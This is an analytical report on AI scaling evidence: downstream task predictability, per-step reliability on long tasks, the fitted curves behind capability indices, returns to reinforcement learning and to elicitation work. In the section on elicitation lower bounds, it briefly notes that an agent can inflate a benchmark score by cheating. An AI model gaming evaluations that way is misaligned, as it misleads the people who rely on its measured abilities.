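*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues that had reported that performance scales predictably with loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit the expected line. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to classify.

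The trends also depended on seemingly minor experimental choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers must measure their loss on a common text. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the common text was web pages, but later when it was computer code. Scores on a test of common sense followed a clean trend in one laboratory's set-up but an erratic one in another's, which offered fewer answer choices.

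One reply is that some failures come from studying too narrow a range of models. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study but a clear trend in another, whose models covered a wider range of losses. If so, the 39% reflects common practice and could rise with better experiments, as Lourie and colleagues acknowledge. The Apple results support this, at least for well-known benchmarks and models that already score above chance.

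Another reply concerns training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with equal pretraining loss have equal capabilities when they learned from the same text, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This finding is useful to a developer comparing its own experiments on one dataset, but it is little help in comparing models across companies or years, because developers keep changing their data.

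Performance is also easier to predict when averaged over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues found that individual tasks were hard to predict but that an average over dozens of them followed loss closely. This is one reason a combined index can rise steadily while the benchmarks in it fluctuate. A forecast of the index therefore gives little warning about any one ability, which is a drawback if that ability is dangerous.

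#### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Scores that fall or stay flat as models grow can improve at larger sizes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions chosen because GPT-3 models got them wrong, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher also scored at chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored over 20 points above it. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but made a 68-billion-parameter model better. Other researchers have documented U-shaped curves, in which scores fall and then recover.

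Zhao and colleagues found one possible reason why accuracy can fall as models grow. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs learned the general method, while the runs that did learn it kept improving. A decline measured on small models is therefore poor evidence that large ones will fail.

### Facts and code

Comparisons between architectures suggested that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its number of parameters. Its coding ability may depend more on the amount of training, because code follows the same rules again and again.

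In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues at Meta trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the answers to 19 sets of questions about facts or code. Compared with the best size for general text, the best size was larger for facts and smaller for code.

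Their standard training text was 58% factual documents and 20% code, so the difference might have come from the mix. To test this, they varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85%, and the share of code from 11% to over 80%, at the smallest budget. Increasing the share of text for a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But at equal shares, facts still needed a larger model than code did, and the best size for facts rose faster as the share grew. The two best sizes matched only when the training text held about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

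The choice of text for measuring loss also changed the recommended model size, by over 30% at the smallest compute budget and over 10% at the three largest. By the Chinchilla replication's law, a model 30% larger than the best size wastes only 2% to 3% of its training compute. The difference between skills matters more for the small, heavily trained models that developers now favour, because these are far from the best split between model size and training data. They should lose more in factual knowledge than in code. DeepSeek's results with its two V4 models are consistent with this, since extra thinking let the smaller model catch up on reasoning but not on knowledge.

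Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and other kinds of reasoning may scale differently. They also measured loss on the reference answer instead of testing whether programs worked, which is harder to study in small models. So the experiment is evidence that the best balance between model size and data differs for facts and reasoning, but it gives no exponent for how fast either improves with compute.

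### Long tasks

When a long answer is scored all-or-nothing, measured accuracy stays near zero until the model gets each token right almost every time. By the same arithmetic, a small gain in the reliability of each step can let a model complete much longer tasks.

Suppose that a model completes each step of a task with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives the formula in Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

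H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps at a 50% chance of finishing | Steps at an 80% chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a single-step test, but makes the feasible task ten times as long. For small error rates, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. For the horizon to double every seven months, as METR first reported for software tasks, the error rate would have to halve every seven months, for example from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.25%, with each halving adding less accuracy than the one before.

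Whether this removes diminishing returns depends on how fast errors fall with compute. If the error rate falls as 1/C^b, task length grows as C^b, so each extra FLOP adds less length than the last unless b is at least 1. If errors fell only as fast as reducible loss does under the Chinchilla replication's law, with an exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute would lengthen feasible tasks by about half.

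#### What happens when models carry out many steps

Sinha and colleagues built a task that requires no planning or knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written-out reasoning, even the best model, which had 32 billion parameters, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones. The gains showed no sign of diminishing, although four sizes per model family were too few to fit a scaling law.

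Models that reason before answering went much further. The researchers also asked models to do many additions in a single turn and measured the longest list each could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The formula converts that length into an implied success rate per step.

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied success rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
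| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

A test of single additions would hardly separate these models, though one managed eighteen times as many steps as another.

#### Where independence fails

The formula's first faulty assumption is that the success rate stays constant. In the dictionary task, it fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers gave models made-up histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers. More errors in the history led to more errors at turn 100, so each mistake made further mistakes more likely. Very large models performed well with a long, error-free history but still did worse when the history contained errors. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect. For the others, the formula overstates how long a task they can complete.

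However, an agent that recovers from a mistake can still complete the task. One that writes software, for example, can run its program, notice a failure and fix it. Sinha and colleagues count any mistake as failure, which suits keeping a running total better than it suits most office work.

The steps of real tasks also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a sign of this in METR's data, where each agent attempts each software task several times. If success depended only on the agent, the task's length and independent chance on each attempt, agents would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of these sets of attempts. The actual share was 83%. Agents mostly either can or can't do a particular task, which suggests that failures often come from one hard part rather than from an equal risk of error at every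 step.

### What the scales assume

The ECI and the time horizon both rest on fitted curves, and the choice of curve affects how large an advance looks.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index assumes that the score of a model with capability M on a benchmark of difficulty D is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

where s is the benchmark's steepness. A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce a large table of scores. No model has to take every test, so long as the tests overlap enough to link them all.

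Which gains count as equal depends on the formula. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a model at the benchmark's level scores 50%, and models one, two and three units above it score 73%, 88% and 95%. These gains count as three equal steps on the index. If Epoch AI had used the S-curve from the normal distribution, which often fits test results about as well, the third step would be about 20% smaller than the first, though the order of the models would hardly change.

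People also design new tests around what current models can almost do, and the fit estimates the difficulty of those tests from the same models' scores. The index can distinguish a large advance in models from a run of tests that are unusually sensitive to small advances only by assuming that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. It is therefore good for ranking models and showing broad trends, but it is weaker evidence that ten-point gains in 2023 and 2026 were equal advances, or that a change in its trend reflects a change in the pace of progress.

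#### The time horizon

For agent j and a task that takes a human t minutes, METR assumes that

ln(odds of success) = a_j − b_j × log₂ t

Each doubling of task length therefore cuts a given agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, dropped this assumption. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, shared by all agents, for how difficulty rises with human time, and fitted it to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks.

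Difficulty for AI systems rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This also fits poorly with a constant risk of error per minute of human work. If the risk were constant, an agent that completes two-minute tasks 50% of the time would complete thirty-minute tasks 0.003% of the time. Judging by the data, its success rate on the longer tasks would be only somewhat lower than 50%.

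Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them to some families of tasks and predicting success on others. Both versions did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fell outside METR's margins of error. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The horizon still grows exponentially in the reanalysis, which mainly affects comparisons between different parts of the curve.

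The new statistical model also gives each AI system an ability score that, like the ECI, makes no reference to time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996), and more closely than the new model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its tasks than of task length in minutes. The chart is still useful for comparing the sizes of two advances, but estimating what an agent can do on tasks that take a person half an hour requires the corrected curve.

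We can't assume that either version holds for other kinds of work. Human time predicts difficulty well for METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak link for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of paid work. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty might level off again or rise more steeply, and anyone who extrapolates a horizon to a month of work is assuming that it does neither.

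## Returns to reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers train a model on its own attempts at tasks, mostly ones whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The base model's loss doesn't reflect these gains, so researchers measure them with task scores.

### One round of training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up for a model with 8 billion parameters. One round has five steps:

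1. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 attempts at each, or 768 in all. Each attempt may use up to 12,288 tokens for working and 2,048 for the solution.
2. A checker marks each attempt right (1) or wrong (0).
3. The training program subtracts the problem's average mark from each attempt's mark. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
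4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with positive numbers become more likely and those in attempts with negative numbers less likely.
5. The adjusted model starts on the next 48 problems.

If all 16 attempts get the same mark, step 3 gives each one zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Problems that are far too hard or far too easy therefore waste compute.

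A round of reinforcement learning can produce 11 million tokens but only 768 grades, each carrying at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Generating attempts (step 1) uses most of the computing resources, even though it should account for only a quarter of the operations, since writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it about six. A model writes its tokens one after another, which keeps chips far below their peak speed. This helps explain why generating attempts took most of the energy in the Olmo 3 reasoning model's post-training.

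### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the pass rate R, the average share of attempts that are right on 1,000 problems kept out of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness.

On a logarithmic axis the curve is symmetric about C_mid, so the most valuable doubling is the one centred there, from 0.71 to 1.41 times C_mid. It adds this share of the whole possible gain:

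(2^(B/2) − 1)/(2^(B/2) + 1)

When performance follows a sigmoid curve in the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, B sets the curve's steepness and C_mid is the compute that yields half of the total gain. A doubling of compute adds the most when it runs from about 0.71 to 1.41 times C_mid. That doubling yields 17% of the total gain if B is 1 and 33% if B is 2. The return to one more GPU-hour peaks earlier, at the very start of training if B is 1 or less and at 0.58 times C_mid if B is 2.

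The next table uses a ceiling of 61%, which Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best recipe. The starting rate of 21% and the midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours are invented.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, B = 1 | Points from last doubling | Pass rate, B = 2 | Points from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29.0% | – | 23.4% | – |
| 2,000 | 34.3% | 5.3 | 29.0% | 5.6 |
| 4,000 | 41.0% | 6.7 | 41.0% | 12.0 |
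| 8,000 | 47.7% | 6.7 | 53.0% | 12.0 |
| 16,000 | 53.0% | 5.3 | 58.6% | 5.6 |
| 32,000 | 56.6% | 3.6 | 60.4% | 1.7 |
| 64,000 | 58.6% | 2.1 | 60.8% | 0.5 |

#### How well early training predicted the end

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for its longest run. In that run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a recipe they call ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because fits that included them were less stable, and predicted the rest. The measured pass rates stayed close to the prediction. The same was true for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000.

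These are short extrapolations, by factors of 2 and 2.8, and accurate forecasts are easy late in an S-curve. In the table, a forecast of no improvement after 32,000 GPU-hours would be wrong by only about 2 points at 64,000. The method is more useful for comparing recipes early in training. Khatri and colleagues fitted the first 8,000 GPU-hours of lower-compute runs and predicted the next 8,000. This works only for recipes that train stably, and some of the recipes they tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

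The curve also describes one model trained on one set of about 53,000 problems, and more compute meant more passes over that set. The ceiling therefore applies to that model and those problems, not to reinforcement learning in general, and the larger model had a higher ceiling.

#### Which choices moved the ceiling

| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Formula for the update in step 4 | Ceiling |
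| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's final layer | Ceiling, from 52% to 61% |
| Number of attempts per round | Ceiling |
| Writing new attempts while the parameters are still changing | Speed |
| How the program averages over tokens and attempts | Speed |
| Rescaling the numbers from step 3 | Speed |
| Order of the problems | Speed |
| Penalty for long answers | Speed |

Precision matters because one program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so even small mismatches distort the update. More precise arithmetic in the final layer reduces the mismatch. If the fitted ceilings are right, no amount of extra compute would have gained those nine points with the less precise arithmetic.

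A performance ceiling is a fitted constant, and few runs come close to it. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, most runs stopped too early to show one. Khatri and colleagues' longer runs are better evidence, but they cover mainly mathematics.

#### Scores without a maximum

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small networks from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores were too uneven to extrapolate because game points don't track learning smoothly, so the researchers compared pairs of agents on the same game levels and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The best rating rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

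On the usual Elo scale, an agent would win about four in five comparisons against one with a tenth of the compute. Its odds of beating a fixed opponent would grow as compute to the power of about 0.6, so its win rate would follow an S-curve like Khatri and colleagues', with an exponent B of about 0.6. The same results can therefore form a straight line in Elo and an S-curve in win rate when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

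The fitted line extrapolated well to budgets up to 100 times larger, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has a scaling law. In Craftax, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. They connect this to the fact that an agent gathers its own training data, so what it has already learned affects what it can learn next.

### How much compute a gain takes

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to achieve the gain that 100 times more inference compute brings. He based this on two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. The charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against each kind of compute. He then checked the result against a later chart of o1 and its successor, o3, on another version of AIME.

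| What grew | Factor | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 | about 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 | 100 | about 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning compute, o1 to o3 | 10,000 | about 26% to 88% |

A tenfold increase in inference compute added about 30 points, while a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about 16. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases to produce the same gain.

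OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. On software and science tests, GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens. Ord infers that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which would fit the same pattern, but OpenAI has not published the figure.

Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first, because developers had spent so little on it. If its compute is a share r of pretraining compute, ten times more of it multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r):

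| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining | Total training compute after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero, early 2025) | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% (Grok 4, judging by xAI's launch chart) | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The scaling in each row produces a similar gain in the middle of the S-curve. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might manage one or two more tenfold increases before scaling reinforcement learning became too expensive. Later gains would have to come mainly from letting models write more, which makes every use more expensive.

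#### Replies to the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task that a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence thin because it consists of a few points read off a chart, with no absolute compute figures. It also argues that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as a common older method's, though the comparison used much less compute than OpenAI did.

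The figure of 10,000 is very sensitive to the slope. If the slope were 25% steeper, the same gain would take about 1,600 times the compute, and if it were twice as steep, only 100 times. Ord's comparison is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning scaled less well than inference for o1 and o3, but it provides little evidence about recipes from late 2026.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. The falling cost weakens Ord's worry about lasting costs for users, but it doesn't measure the return to reinforcement learning.

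The highest score on Epoch AI's index kept rising after Ord's article, from 156 in February 2026 to 162 in June. Since OpenAI's pretraining loss was also falling faster by then, the rise doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was still yielding worthwhile gains.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has some ability to solve it but is unreliable. Reinforcement learning may mostly turn such rare successes into frequent ones. To test this, researchers compare the model's coverage before and after training, where coverage is the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts.

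*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but that the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. As an invented example, suppose that a base model has a 5% chance per attempt on each of 80 problems out of 100 and no chance on the others. After training, it has an 80% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 problems on average and the trained model solves 48, but with many attempts their totals approach 80 and 60.

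| Attempts per problem | Problems solved by the base model | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48 |
| 10 | 32 | 60 |
| 27 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 60 |

Training made this model twelve times better at a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it could solve at all.

Such a result is plausible because most of the training signal comes from problems that the model already solves fairly often. If the model's chance of solving a problem is 1 in 1,000, a round of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. When every attempt in a round fails, the model learns nothing directly from that problem.

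Longer training gives rare successes more chances to occur, and progress on easier problems can make success on harder ones more likely. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some tasks that its base model failed however many attempts it was given. Wen and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection, that a base model given hundreds of attempts sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, the trained models still outperformed the base models.

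Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many in METR's tests of agents. Epoch AI and Ord agree that the training does this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.

On long tasks, the distinction between giving a model new abilities and making its existing ones more reliable matters little in practice. A model that completes each step correctly 90% of the time would need about 26,000 attempts for an even chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, it would succeed on 37% of attempts. The base model's rare success is also useful only if someone can recognise it among thousands of failures.

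Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence that short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics and code mostly make a model more reliable at what its base model can already do, but it is weak evidence that longer and more varied training has the same limit. The later results are better evidence on that question. Developers don't publish coverage before and after frontier reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how often this training produces a solution that the base model would practically never find.

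### Nearly equal loss, different scores

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI compares loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures from it:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's long reasoning, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. If the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 is typical, lowering loss by 0.028 raises the score by 10 points. Matching o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o through pretraining alone would then require lowering loss by about 0.06, which would have taken almost three years at the rate OpenAI's loss fell before 2026. This conversion is based on one pair of models, which may also differ in post-training.

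The 22 points combine the direct return to reinforcement learning with the effect of longer reasoning, since o1 and o3 also write much longer working before they answer. Ord separated these effects for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, by comparing it with its predecessor at different output lengths. At equal length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to use about 30 times as many tokens productively, which Ord attributes to reinforcement learning.

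Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The gain from 130 to 133 came before Anthropic had a reasoning model, so long reasoning can't explain it.

Kaplan warns that a developer held to a fixed loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than further pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic also points out that developers under such a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

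### Two breaks in the trend

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The date is uncertain because the best scores had barely moved for a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, each uncertain by several points. OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024.

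Reinforcement learning is a good explanation for this break. OpenAI's base-model loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI also found the faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where checkable answers are plentiful, and could not confirm it elsewhere. However, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that people design benchmarks around current models, so the ECI and METR's time horizon might share an artefact instead of confirming each other.

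#### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4.

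METR guesses that help from AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The explanation requires AI to help researchers a great deal, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Because growth in training compute also drives progress, doubling the overall pace requires better methods to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast. If discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments, and that compute grows no faster, then effective labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure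 to about 10 because further improvements keep getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a productivity gain of about 12 times from internal models. The closeness of the two figures is encouraging, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

#### A gain that arrived late

nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break should not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024. The two speed-ups were of similar size, and nobody credited OpenAI's to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough. If reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's break, it could also explain a similar one at Anthropic a year or so later.

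Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its models' scores began rising faster. So nostalgebraist's argument holds only if Anthropic started using reinforcement learning on a large scale later, and the company hasn't published the figures that would show whether it did.

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, and Anthropic's also seems to have started falling faster. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can't directly lower the base model's loss, so something else must have improved in 2026, whether through AI assistance, more compute or delayed work. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists a one-off rise in compute, chance and catching up as possible explanations for the apparent acceleration.

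METR's and nostalgebraist's accounts are partly compatible, since reinforcement learning could have started Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 and AI assistance could have sustained it. The public evidence supports a role for reinforcement learning at the start, but it isn't enough to test METR's claim about what came later.

#### What data would decide

The most useful missing figures are each model's pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. If Anthropic's reinforcement learning compute grew a hundredfold around the break and then levelled off, that would strongly support nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some public data on how the company allocates compute, but separating the two explanations would require a breakdown by model and training stage.

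Developers could also save versions of one base model after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and score them all with the same allowance of output tokens. This would separate the return to training from the return to longer answers. Repeating the test with an older training recipe would show how much newer methods have increased the gain from additional training. To measure how much AI assistance contributes, a company could give some research teams its newest models and others only older ones, with the same compute for experiments, and compare how much compute each team's improvements save.

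Future scores will also help show what caused the acceleration. If the cause was a late start in reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should settle or slow as that training becomes a large part of its budget. If the cause was AI assistance, the pace should rise again as the assistants improve, unless further discoveries become harder just as quickly. In that case, it should also rise at other companies with equally good assistants, and on tasks whose answers a program can't check.

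## Returns to prompting, tools and other elicitation work

Elicitation work, such as writing better prompts or building a scaffold, costs far less than pretraining, but its returns are much less regular than those to compute.

### Effort and lower bounds

Elicitation effort has no single unit, so studies variously report engineers' time, labelled examples, scaffold versions and the compute used for fine-tuning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others. In a 2024 experiment, METR built four versions of a scaffold, collected 8,947 human ratings of an agent's possible actions and allowed 500,000 tokens per task.

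A model's ability on a set of tasks is the best score it could get with any prompt, tools and scaffold within a given budget. Evaluators try only a few combinations, so the score they measure is a lower bound on that ability, and it can be far below it if they put little effort into elicitation. Starace cites a comparison by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

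A low score alone doesn't show how far elicitation could raise it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. The model's starting score can be the same in both cases, even zero, but bringing out an existing ability may take very little data and compute.

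A score can also be too high because the agent cheated, or because the tester tried many scaffolds and reported only the best result. If ten scaffolds are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Retesting the top-scoring scaffold on fresh questions removes this bias.

### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues made the first broad estimate of how much elicitation work improves AI capabilities. They estimated the compute-equivalent gain from each of five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning.

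"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) estimates the gains from tools, prompting and other enhancements using published results rather than new experiments. It looks for cases where an enhanced model beat a larger plain one, and takes the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

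| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of each use, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | over 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Prompting | over 9 | none | 10 |
| LATS, an agent tested on writing code | Scaffolding | over 10 | none | 80 |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Solution choice | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
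| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuned on human demonstrations and preferences | Data | over 3,900 | 0.31% | 1 |

Most of the gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. InstructGPT's very large gain applies to following instructions, which models learn slowly from pretraining alone. It showed no gain on many other language tests.

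These estimates are best read as a record of successes, because most come from the papers that introduced each technique, which report results on benchmarks where the technique helps. The estimates also leave out the researchers' labour.

### An outside team's attempt to add more

METR's 2024 experiment measured how much an outside team could improve a model that its developer had already post-trained. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website or answering science questions.

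| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as released in June 2023, same scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| The same release with METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. METR then switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes together added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's work multiplied the odds of success by about eight, and METR's by about 1.4.

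The order of the two efforts probably exaggerates the contrast. METR started after OpenAI had removed the easiest failures, and it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface. It had also spent just a day or two on prompting the base model, and more work there would have reduced OpenAI's share of the gains. Still, the result is good evidence that testing a base model can miss most of the capability that modest post-training would bring out. It is weaker evidence that little more can be gained after that, and METR expected substantial room for improvement.

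More scaffolding did not always raise scores. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold when run with the same model.

### Agents that stop too early

Some of the possible gain from elicitation comes from getting an agent to use more of its budget. In June 2026, researchers studied this with a task in which an agent had to work out what a hidden judge liked in poems. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote prompts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote poems from them. The judge, also Opus 4.6, scored the poems. Each score used one label from a fixed budget, and the agent's result was the score of its final prompt.

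The researchers split each result into two parts:

gain = labels used × average gain per label

They called the first factor propensity and the second efficiency. Propensity was a real limit. Agents with larger budgets used more labels in total but a much smaller share of those available to them.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Tell the agent that the task is learnable and near-perfect scores are possible, and advise it to keep testing different ideas | More gain per label, with no more labels used |
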